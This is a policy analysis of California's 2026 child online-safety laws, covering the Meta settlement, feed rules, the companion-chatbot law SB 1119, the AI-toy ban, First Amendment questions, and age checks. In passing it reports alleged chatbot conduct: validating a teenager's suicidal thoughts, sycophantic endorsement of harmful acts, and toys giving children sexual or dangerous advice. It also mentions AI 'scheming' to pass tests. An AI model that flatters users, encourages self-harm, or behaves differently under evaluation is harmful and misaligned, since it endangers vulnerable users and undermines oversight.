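Some of the most damaging evidence had already become public in November 2025, when Reuters reported on court filings about a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the research. Meta said the study's method was flawed. Documents like these can help prove negligence or deception by showing what a company knew or suspected, but the company may have overestimated or underestimated the harm.

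The Los Angeles case shows that a jury can find a platform's design negligent and that a judge can uphold the verdict despite Section 230. The verdict doesn't measure how much social media harms the average teenager, because the jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence had more likely than not contributed substantially to one woman's injury. People who were badly hurt are also far more likely to sue. If an app seriously injured one in every 1,000 of 20 million young users, 20,000 of them could have good claims, yet the average effect across all users might be too small for a survey to detect. The New Mexico verdict is even weaker evidence about health, because the state's consumer law penalized misleading statements.

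For this reason, the verdicts are better evidence for AB 2 than for AB 1709. AB 2 compensates a child who proves that a company injured her, and it can be worthwhile even if such children are rare. AB 1709 changes the service for every user under 16, including those who had no problem with it, so its benefits depend much more on how the features affect teenagers in general.

### The Meta settlement

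The amount of a settlement is also a poor measure of harm, because it reflects what the defendant feared losing. In July, Meta calculated that the states' demands totaled more than $1.4 trillion, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). Meta had reason to make the demands look absurd, but if it took that figure seriously, settling for $17.1 billion would have made sense even with about a 1-in-80 chance of losing the full amount.

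Press reports put the settlement at anywhere from $17 billion to $18 billion and disagreed about how many states had joined. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists every participant: 47 states (all except Texas, Florida and New Mexico), the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and Puerto Rico. Only 29 states were parties to the federal case on trial, which explains the lower counts in some reports.

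Meta will pay this group at least $12.1 billion over ten years. It will pay another $5 billion if other major social media companies agree to similar protections, Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reported. Texas reached a separate settlement for more than $1 billion, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Some headlines include that settlement and put the total at $18 billion. California's share is between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion. Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement on 26 August, the day it became public.

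The settlement's maximum, spread over ten years, is $1.71 billion a year, or about 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Lowenthal said the settlement did not go far enough, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payments "peanuts" in a post that Newsday quoted. New Mexico's attorney general objected that the settlement left out protections his state had already won at trial (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

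Meta denied the states' accusations throughout the case, and no jury ruled on them. In a statement reported by PBS, the company described the settlement as a partnership with the states to "set a new industry standard" and urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar measures. If they do, Meta will owe more money, but its rivals will no longer be able to offer teenagers a less restricted app.

The settlement's design rules overlap with AB 1709 less than one might expect.

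| | Meta settlement | AB 1709 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services | Facebook and Instagram | All covered platforms |
| Users protected | Under 18 | Under 16 |
| Personalized feed | Users may choose a feed without personalization | Banned |
| Autoplay | Not among the changes California announced | Banned |
| Time limit | Two hours a day by default | None |
| Overnight use | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. by default | No limit |
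| Notifications | Blocked by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | No limit unless the Attorney General adds one |
| Like and reaction counts | Hidden from minors | No limit unless the Attorney General adds one |
| Parents' role | May lift the time limit and overnight block | No consent option |
| Oversight | Independent auditor and a court order | Civil penalties |

If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the overnight block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also bar users under 18 from filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, improve its detection of minors, remove children under 13 and respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content.

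Two of these terms, the limits on like counts and on notifications, resemble parts of SB 976 that courts have blocked. Meta can still agree to them, because a company may give up rights that a state could not take away by statute. The feed option adds little in California, where AB 1709 and SB 976 will together restrict personalized feeds for everyone under 18 from January. Teenagers in states without such laws will gain more from it.

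Both sides in the AB 1709 case can use the settlement. By agreeing to provide an unpersonalized feed, Meta has made it harder to argue that building one is an unreasonable burden. But Meta can also tell a judge that the settlement achieves much of what California wants while leaving teenagers and parents a choice. Bonta himself promised that it would "make social media less dangerous for our kids". AB 1709 could fail strict scrutiny if a workable alternative would restrict less speech. For now, California can answer that the settlement binds only Meta and does nothing for a 15-year-old on TikTok. That answer would be much weaker if TikTok and Google accepted the same terms.

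## The chatbot and toy laws: industry support, speech claims and federal preemption

SB 1119, the chatbot law, has met much less resistance than AB 1709. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked Newsom to sign it, and no company appears to have sued over it. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027, so companies that dislike them have less reason to sue soon. But the law raises speech questions in some ways harder than those about feeds, because a chatbot produces its own sentences.

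### What SB 1119 requires

The law covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as artificial friends. The definition excludes customer service bots, many video game characters and simple voice assistants.

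From 1 January 2027, operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. As under AB 1709, they must use the device's age signal if there is one, and otherwise the method set under SB 976, for example when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser. The Attorney General's proposed rules would accept facial age estimation or government identification, but not a user's own statement of age.

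The remaining duties start in July. Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, a user under 18 gets these default settings:

- a limit of one hour per session and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots
- no push notifications
- no use of earlier conversations in later ones, with some exceptions

Only a parent with a linked account may change the defaults, so a 17-year-old whose parents never link an account is limited to two hours.

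The chatbot must tell minors that they are talking to an AI and repeat this during long conversations. Operators must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behavior, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. Others concern the relationship a child may form with the chatbot, such as expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support and flattering the child excessively.

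If an operator concludes that a child is likely to harm or kill herself soon, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to hers, connect her quickly to a crisis line, or do both. It can therefore choose the crisis line without alerting a parent, although CalMatters reported at the signing that operators must alert parents. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the records for at least three years.

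The rules restrict advertising but do not ban it. If a 15-year-old asks about running shoes, the chatbot may show her a labeled shoe advertisement in that session. The operator may not use the question to build a profile of her, and it may not sell her personal information.

Operators must assess the risks to children and take measures that reasonably reduce them before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. They must also have an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that, but companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. That exemption will probably cover many makers of specialist companion apps, the products closest to what worried lawmakers.

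SB 1119 repeals the parts of an earlier law, SB 243, that protect users whom an operator knows to be minors. The repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement rules start six months later. In between, California will have no specific requirement that chatbots remind minors to take breaks or that operators take measures against sexual content for them. Operators must still maintain a suicide protocol, and they may keep their other safeguards voluntarily.

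**Who can sue.** Public prosecutors may seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families may sue for actual damages if a company violates the rules on the crisis protocol, default settings, AI notices, other safeguards for children or the 14 prohibited behaviors. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

Families have no claim under SB 1119 for a failed age check. An operator that bars minors is exempt from nearly all of the law's duties, though it must still check ages and publish how it does so. If a 14-year-old gets past the check on an adults-only chatbot, the company can argue that the rules on flattery, romance and time limits never applied to it. Her parents could still sue for ordinary negligence, because SB 1119 leaves other remedies in place.

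### From Adam Raine's death to the signed law

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, advised him on methods and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. They also allege that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Proving this would help show that a safer design was feasible. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the case with other product liability suits over ChatGPT.

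The day after the Raines sued, State Senator Steve Padilla wrote to his colleagues about Adam's death to promote SB 243 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, 2025). The bill became California's first law on companion chatbots when Newsom signed it in October 2025. For users known to be minors, it required a notice that the chatbot was an AI, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexual content.

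Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of sexual interactions with a child. The California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) shows that senators had already narrowed the bill in September, removing whistleblower protections and a restriction on using children's data to train AI. Newsom still feared that the bill would "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots.

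His concern was reasonable because a language model generates text from statistical patterns, and its developer cannot list every reply in advance. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one in a million conversations with minors and has five million such conversations a day. Five dangerous answers a day are foreseeable, so AB 1064 would arguably have required the company to exclude minors, however good its safeguards were. The most important difference between the two bills is that the test under SB 1119 is whether the company's precautions were reasonable.

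Critics also said AB 1064 would have required chatbots to be factually accurate, which would have left regulators to decide what is true, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). SB 1119 has no such requirement.

**The ballot measure.** Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, blamed the technology lobby for the veto. When OpenAI announced within a day of the veto that it planned to allow erotica for verified adults, Bauer-Kahan accused it of hypocrisy (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation*, 2025). Less than three months later, in January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged the competing ballot initiatives they had been preparing into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the combined measure, which would have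 required age checks and banned advertising aimed at children.

Other child safety groups objected to the measure. An open letter in March urged people to "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California", and the advocacy group Children Now said the measure had loopholes and was hard to enforce. The two partners put the measure on hold. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks then used its framework as the starting point for their own bills, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a 1 July hearing. OpenAI therefore helped shape the law even though its ballot measure never reached voters.

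**Changes over the summer.** The table compares the version before that hearing with the law.

| | June 2026 version | Signed law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier conversations | Deleted within 48 hours unless a parent consents to memory | Memory off by default, with exceptions |
| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | No praise or flattery out of proportion to the context |
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before a new or substantially changed release |
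| Audits | Every year | Every two years, with smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
| Alerts to a linked parent | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | In an imminent self-harm emergency, an alert or access to a crisis line |
| Punitive damages | Expressly available | Not mentioned |
| Family lawsuits | For actual harm from a violation | For actual harm from violations of five listed duties |

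Most of these changes helped the companies, but some helped child safety advocates. The bans on romantic interest, on claims of a special relationship and on encouraging emotional reliance were apparently added after the June version, since the committee's summary of that version does not mention them. Staff had suggested moving closer to a New York bill that addressed simulated intimacy.

### Who supported the chatbot law

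OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom on 28 August that it "strongly supports" SB 1119. The company had launched ChatGPT for Teens ten days earlier, with parental controls and extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. The law would require competitors to build much of what OpenAI already had, so the company had a commercial reason to support it as well as a public one.

The company argued in its letter that memory helps a chatbot apply safeguards consistently and notice worrying patterns. This is plausible, since a child who mentions hopelessness on Monday and says goodbye to friends on Thursday may look safe in either conversation alone. But memory can also deepen a child's attachment, and the Raines' complaint concerns months of conversations. As a compromise, the law lets operators keep information needed for safety and, for users aged 16 and 17, turn memory on by default if they have effective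 controls against safeguards weakening over time. OpenAI's letter describes the bill as preserving memory for ages 13 through 17, but the text allows memory by default only for ages 16 and 17.

Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI's chief executive tried to speak to the governor in the last week before the vote. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly. That Friday, lawmakers narrowed families' right to sue, but the report does not show that Altman caused the change.

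The July analysis lists no AI developer among the bill's supporters or opponents. Trade groups raised the industry's objections instead. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) and allies including CCIA and TechNet called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. They objected to annual assessments, vague terms and punitive damages, and the final text meets several of those objections. TechNet also complained that the time limits would apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. Lawmakers kept the limits, so this complaint still applies. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said the audits would burden small companies disproportionately, but the later revenue exemption largely solves that problem.

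Some advocates thought the bill was too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego objected to counting psychological harm only when it is "severe", and pointed out that toy makers are not legally allowed to cause children minor burns. It also wanted risk assessments to consider "scheming", in which an AI system behaves well during a test to pass it. The signed law keeps the word "severe" and does not mention scheming.

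Oakland Privacy wanted the protections to cover adults too and recommended audits every two years, which lawmakers adopted. No medical association appears on either side of the July list, so clinicians influenced the debate mainly through research and reports about their patients.

### The four-year ban on chatbot toys

SB 867 bans making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot, or offering one to a retailer, from 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). The law defines a toy as any physical item that a company designs, advertises or makes for under-16s to play with. It does not ban owning a chatbot toy, so families may keep any they already have.

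Padilla's first draft covered toys for children aged 12 and under, a later version covered toys for anyone under 18, and the final law covers toys for children under 16. The bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 to 1.

Because SB 867 uses SB 243's definition of companion chatbot, it still allows some talking toys. A doll that plays recorded sentences is legal. A bear that answers questions with a language model but forgets the child after each session may also be legal, since its maker could argue that the bear cannot sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. A parent can also still give a six-year-old a tablet with a chatbot app, because a general-purpose tablet isn't a toy. SB 1119 would apply to that app.

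The toy ban carries the same remedies as SB 243. An injured person may recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A seller could owe far more than the price of the toy, although a buyer whose child enjoyed the toy may have trouble showing an injury.

Children Now sponsored the bill, and the consumer group CALPIRG supported it. The California Legislature's *SB 867 (Padilla)* lists two opponents, the California Retailers Association and the Civil Justice Association of California, which lobbies for limits on lawsuits. That summary names no toy manufacturer.

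Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* argues that a ban removes toy makers' incentive to compete on safety, since even the safest chatbot toy would be illegal. It points out that ordinary toy law identifies a hazard and sets a standard for it. The bill's supporters answer that nobody has yet written standards for these toys, and that four years gives lawmakers time to do so. But SB 867 doesn't order any agency to write them. If nobody does, the ban will expire in 2031 with the problem unsolved, or lawmakers will have to extend it.

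The ban would probably survive a toy maker's claim that it unfairly burdens trade between states because most toys sold in California come from elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Like the pork law, SB 867 treats local and outside companies the same.

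### What the tests of chatbots and toys found

Lawmakers relied on lawsuits, reports from parents and a few tests. The strongest controlled evidence in the July analysis is a 2026 study by Stanford computer scientists in *Science* on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. They found that AI replies validated users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often, on average, than replies from human volunteers did. That figure is relative, so if humans approved of 40 out of 100 such acts, the AI would approve of about 60.

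In the study's experiments, even one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more, so a company that trains its chatbot to please users may make the chatbot worse for them. These findings support SB 1119's rule on flattery. But the participants were adults, and the researchers measured their attitudes after brief use, not their mental health after months of use.

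The analysis also reports that a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco had treated 15 patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use. OpenAI's data suggested that about 560,000 of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, or about 0.07%, might show signs of psychosis or mania. Many people have such symptoms without using chatbots, and neither figure shows whether chatbots make them more common. OpenAI's figure may still justify a crisis protocol, because a company with that many vulnerable users needs to know how its product responds to them.

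According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Padilla supported the toy law by citing toys that had given children sexual advice and told them how to find knives and matches at home. These examples match the findings of a November 2025 investigation by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer research group related to CALPIRG. Its staff held long conversations with a handful of AI toys, and the worst answers came from Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model. Padilla also said a Common Sense Media review supported pausing sales until manufacturers had fixed the toys' dangers.

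Investigators in such tests are usually adults who try to provoke failures. That is a sensible way to find out whether a toy can fail, but it does not show how often toys fail with an ordinary six-year-old. Testing a few toys also reveals little about the best product on the market. The evidence is therefore enough to justify safety standards, but it is weaker support for banning every toy in the category.

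However, a clean test can miss rare dangerous answers. If a toy gets through 300 test conversations without a dangerous answer, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%. If 100,000 children each had one conversation a day, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 dangerous conversations daily. A manufacturer would need thousands of realistic tests to rule out rare but serious failures, and the risk assessments under SB 1119 have the same problem.

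### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

The First Amendment would hardly limit SB 1119 if a chatbot's replies were not speech. No appeals court has settled that question for the companies SB 1119 covers. The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following an intense relationship with a chatbot on the app Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims and compared its chatbots to characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

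Judge Anne Conway let the case continue in May 2025, saying she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. Her ruling was less final than Akin Gump's headline suggests, because she declined to accept the company's argument at an early stage of the case. She also ruled that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, as the National Law Review explains. Her decision does not bind judges in California, and no appeals court will review it because the case later settled.

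Those who doubt that chatbot output is speech emphasize that it has no human speaker. Unlike a newspaper article, which an editor reads before printing, a chatbot's reply reaches a teenager without anyone at OpenAI having read it. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI system makes more of the decisions itself. The Assembly committee's staff went further, adopting Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein's view that the First Amendment allows the government to stop an AI that is "operating on its own."

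But Sunstein also wrote that restricting an AI's speech might violate the rights of human beings, and this is the companies' best argument. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive propaganda mailed from abroad, without relying on any rights of the foreign senders. Similarly, a chatbot may have no rights while its reader does. The staff analysis also quotes an article by Eugene Volokh and two colleagues to support the point that AI programs have no self to express, but it omits the article's conclusion that the law should generally protect AI output, largely because of users' rights.

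Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that if the First Amendment did not protect chatbot output, a government could order chatbots to recognize only two genders. The free speech group FIRE argued in a brief that Conway had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticized her ruling.

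Developers could also claim speech rights of their own. OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, including special principles for users under 18. People wrote these standards for what the product says, which makes them similar to the content rules that the Supreme Court treated as expressive in *Moody*. Judge Davila thought that a personalized feed had no message of its own. That description fits a chatbot less well, because a chatbot composes an answer instead of choosing among other people's posts. This also makes Section 230 harder for a chatbot company to use, because nobody else supplied the answer.

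Courts will probably protect at least some chatbot output, if only for the sake of the people reading it, but SB 1119 could still survive. California would have a compelling reason to stop chatbots from encouraging children to kill themselves, and a rule limited to such encouragement restricts very little other speech. Staff defended the bill on this basis, saying it mainly covered statements that would get an adult into legal trouble if made to a child.

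Their defense is weaker for some rules in the final law, because an adult may lawfully flatter a teenager or offer emotional support. The rule on consciousness is especially hard to defend because it lets a chatbot deny being conscious but not claim to be. Philosophers disagree about machine consciousness, so a challenger could call this viewpoint discrimination. California can answer that it is protecting children from manipulation by a commercial product, not settling a philosophical debate. The rules on flattery and consciousness seem the most vulnerable to a legal challenge, and those on self-harm the least.

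### Notices, time limits and reports to parents

The First Amendment also restricts the state's power to make companies say things. Under a test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts usually let states require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product. A notice that the user is talking to an AI seems to meet this test easily, because it is true and tells a child something useful.

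The warning labels under AB 56, the state's 2025 social media law, are more open to dispute than SB 1119's simpler notice. NetChoice challenged the labels in Los Angeles in October 2026 (Bilyk, 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*). NetChoice says the state is forcing platforms to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. Researchers disagree about how far social media harms mental health, so NetChoice can call the labels controversial. A ruling against them would not necessarily threaten SB 1119's notice.

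The chatbot law's risk assessments are more likely to be challenged, because they resemble the impact assessments that the Ninth Circuit blocked in the Age-Appropriate Design Code. SB 1119 requires operators to evaluate severe psychological harm and publish how they prevent it, and that harm is hard to separate from what the chatbot says. California's best reply is that operators are assessing their own product, while the older code made companies judge and restrict other people's speech. Operators also have to publish only a general description of their methods.

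The two-hour limit is closer to Virginia's blocked one-hour limit than to SB 976's one-hour default on feeds, because a student who reaches it loses the entire chatbot, including help with chemistry. If the output is speech, the limit restricts useful answers along with harmful ones. The state could argue that two hours is generous and that a parent can extend it, but that option doesn't help a teenager whose parents won't link an account.

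Requiring companies to report information from private conversations to parents may discourage teenagers from describing suicidal thoughts at all. A gay teenager with hostile parents may also be in danger at home if the alert reveals why he is distressed. California's constitution protects minors' privacy, and the state's Supreme Court relied on that protection in 1997 to strike down a law requiring parental consent for a minor's abortion.

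On the other hand, parents cannot help with a danger they don't know about, and the state could have no stronger reason for disclosure than preventing an imminent suicide. SB 1119 reduces the legal risk by warning the child that alerts are possible, excusing an alert that might cause serious harm, and allowing the crisis-line alternative. This part of the law is more likely to survive a court challenge than the rigid 12-hour alert in the June version.

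### What Washington can do to the state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department established the task force in January 2026. The order also required the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, and was meant to deny some federal broadband money to states that had them.

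*California Proposes First-in-Nation Ban on AI-Powered Toys for Children* noted that the order contained an exemption. The exemption, which covers child safety among other subjects, appears in the part that asks the president's advisers to draft a bill for Congress. It says that the draft should not override otherwise lawful state protections for children. But the order does not expressly stop the task force from suing over such a law, though a suit against a statute named after Adam Raine would be politically awkward.

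An executive order cannot cancel SB 1119 or SB 867 by itself. A president's instructions bind federal officials, but they override state law only when the Constitution or Congress gives the president that power. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts follow an international court's ruling just by issuing a memorandum. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but only with authority from Congress.

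The task force would therefore need a separate legal ground, such as a conflict with an existing federal statute. SB 1119 may conflict with federal privacy rules in one small way. Those rules let parents have data about their children under 13 deleted, while SB 1119 requires operators to keep records of serious self-harm conversations for three years. The federal rule would prevail where the two conflict. SB 1119 says that it does not require anyone to violate federal law, so a court would have little reason to strike down anything beyond the record-keeping duty in those cases.

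Congress could override state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, partly because of concerns about children. The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors, a stricter rule than SB 1119's. The SAFE BOTS Act, introduced in the House that December, resembled California's milder SB 243. It would have required notices that the chatbot is an AI, crisis information and reminders to take breaks. As introduced, it would also have overridden state laws on the same matters.

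A federal law like the House bill could therefore leave California's children with fewer protections. It would most likely override SB 1119's notices and crisis protocol, because it covers those subjects too. SB 1119's audits and advertising limits might survive, depending on how broadly judges read "the same matters". A federal law that set only minimum standards would leave all of SB 1119 in place.

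OpenAI backed SB 1119 and three other California AI bills while asking Congress for mandatory national rules on advanced AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The company justified state action by "the absence of federal action" (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any preemption bill it has not passed by then dies. Supporters would have to start again in the new Congress, with six months left before most of SB 1119 takes effect.

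## Evidence from age limits and age checks already in use

The headline of Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Signed 13 New Laws to Protect Kids From Technology* (2026), a CalMatters story by Jocelyn Wiener that appeared the day after the signing, included the question "Will They Work?" LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) repeated the question two days later. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media told Wiener that this was "Big Tech's Big Tobacco moment", and Ted Lempert, president of Children Now, said that a series of "really horrific events" had convinced policymakers to act. Both were mainly explaining why the laws passed. Public anger may keep lawmakers interested if a law disappoints, but it won't help apps identify underage users. The main doubt in CalMatters' coverage came from EFF, which expected AB 1709 to shut under-16s out of social media.

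Steyer's comparison with tobacco suggests one way to find out. Since the 1990s, federal law has required states to send underage buyers into shops and count how many sell them cigarettes. California could similarly open test accounts and see what TikTok shows a user whose phone reports that she is 14, though AB 1709 doesn't require anyone to do this.

It will be harder to tell whether the laws make teenagers happier or healthier. Wiener points out that schools began enforcing smartphone limits in July, and the Meta settlement followed in August. AB 1709, the age signal and the warning labels all start in January. If teenagers' mental health improves in 2027, researchers will struggle to tell which change caused it.

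### From phone setup to the feed

AB 1709 depends first on the age signal that AB 1043 created. Newsom signed AB 1856, a revision of AB 1043, on the same day as AB 1709, so AB 1856 is almost certainly the age-checking law in the package. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), shows the steps from a user's new phone to her feed.

Suppose a 14-year-old gets a phone in February 2027. When her mother sets it up, the operating system requires her to enter the main user's age or birth date. When the girl installs and opens TikTok, the app must request her age bracket from the phone or the app store. It receives the bracket, at least 13 and under 16, but not her birth date.

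From then on, the law treats TikTok as knowing her age bracket, even if the company ignores the signal. The same applies if she logs in to TikTok's website from that phone. Under AB 1709, TikTok must now either give her an account without a personalized feed or autoplay, or refuse her an account. If she has an account, she will probably see posts from accounts she follows, newest first.

All of this depends on the mother's answer, which nobody checks. The *FAQ Digital Age Assurance Act* (2025) explains that AB 1043 only requires the account holder to "indicate" an age, whereas similar laws in Utah and Texas require app stores to verify it. This lighter requirement helped the bill win support from Meta and Google, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* (2025).

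The girl could also set up the phone herself and claim to be 22. The statute requires the account holder to be an adult or the user's parent, but it doesn't require the phone to check this. The phone would then report her as an adult to every app she installs. Many apps already accept a false birth date, but she used to have to enter one in each app. But a parent who sets up the phone correctly now has to enter the child's age only once.

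### When the signal is wrong or missing

A platform must treat the signal as the main evidence of age unless it has "clear and convincing information" that the signal is wrong. In American law, "clear and convincing" usually means highly probable, a higher standard than more likely than not. AB 1856 gives the example of a parent telling the company how old a child on a family account is. The Legislature was partly responding to streaming services, which had asked how the law would treat shared accounts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026).

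The table applies these rules to some likely cases.

| Signal | Other information | How the platform should probably treat the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 to 15 | None | As under 16 |
| Adult | Her mother has listed her as 14 on a linked account | As under 16 |
| Adult | The platform's software puts the chance that she is under 16 at 60% | As an adult under AB 1856, though AB 1709 may demand a further check |
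| 13 to 15 | Reliable proof that she is 17 | As 17, so autoplay is allowed and a parent may consent to a personalized feed |
| Adult, because the tablet is her father's | None | As an adult, and AB 1856 imposes no liability for the mistake |
| None | None | According to the age-check method set under SB 976 |

The third case could cause the most trouble. AB 1856 forbids a company to disregard strong evidence it already has, but doesn't require it to look for any. A company that never runs software to detect children will have less evidence that contradicts the signal. AB 1709 requires "reasonable measures", which may include looking for such evidence, but a court would have to decide that. Meta has less freedom here than its rivals because its settlement with the states requires it to improve its detection of minors.

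Many age signals will be missing at first. For phones set up before 1 January 2027, Apple, Google and other makers of operating systems have until July to offer a screen for entering the user's age. App developers have the same deadline to request signals for recently updated apps that people have already installed. Operating system makers must require an age on new phones but need only allow users to enter one on older phones, so some families may never do so. AB 1709 still applies from 1 January, so platforms will have to find another way to identify many of their youngest users for the first six months.

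The gap on computers will last longer. An early version of AB 1856 would have created signals for browsers and for websites that must check ages, but lawmakers dropped this plan over the summer, according to EFF, which welcomed the change. The final law also exempts operating systems that anyone may copy and modify, such as most versions of Linux. If a teenager opens YouTube in a browser on a school or library computer, YouTube may receive no signal.

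### The draft rules for other age checks

When a platform receives no age signal, AB 1709 refers it to the rules that the Attorney General is writing under SB 976. The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in May, would require age checks that produce consistent and measurable results. Platforms would have to take steps against cheating and let users appeal. A platform that decides a user is a minor on its phone app would also have to treat that user as a minor on its website.

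The draft regulations would accept face scans, government identification, cryptographic proofs and software that estimates age from how someone uses an app, according to a summary by the law firm Jones Day, *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026). Another firm, Alston & Bird (2026), adds that an inconclusive result would not count and that a platform could not insist on government identification.

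The draft's refusal to accept a user's own statement of age is hard to reconcile with the device signal. SB 976 lets a platform show a personalized feed to someone it has "actual knowledge" is an adult, and under AB 1856 a company that receives a signal has actual knowledge of the user's age range. Together, the two laws seem to let a platform rely on a false birth date typed into a phone, even though it couldn't rely on the same date typed into TikTok. The state could argue that a parent is more likely to be present when a child's phone is set up than when she joins TikTok, but that will be untrue for many 15-year-olds.

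The draft rules also test for the wrong age for AB 1709's purposes. SB 976 protects everyone under 18, so the rules test whether a user is an adult. A method that does this reliably may be poor at distinguishing a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. This matters less for feeds, because anyone who can't show that they are an adult loses the personalized feed unless a parent consents. Whether the user is under 16 determines whether that consent counts and whether videos may play automatically.

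Platforms would have to publish how often their methods correctly identify minors. These reports could become the best public evidence on whether the laws are working, especially if the final rules also require results for users under 16. But the department's notice mentions no maximum error rate, so a company might comply despite a high one as long as it could call its method reasonably effective. CCIA worries that people could misuse reports about the indicators a platform relies on. That concern is fair, since describing how software spots children may help them avoid it, but overall error rates would reveal very little about how the software works.

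The department estimates that age checks would cost an operator with the largest possible user base an average of $82,707 in the first year. This looks low for a service with millions of Californian users. It is also less than the $100,000 penalty an operator could face under AB 1709 for negligently giving autoplay to four children.

Platforms don't yet have final rules to follow. The California Department of Justice's page on the rules, *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026), lists them as still under review after the public comment period. Another state office must then approve them, which may take 30 working days. A full review would have had to start by about mid-November to finish by the legal deadline of 1 January. If the rules are late, platforms will have no official method to use for the many phones that send no signal when AB 1709 begins.

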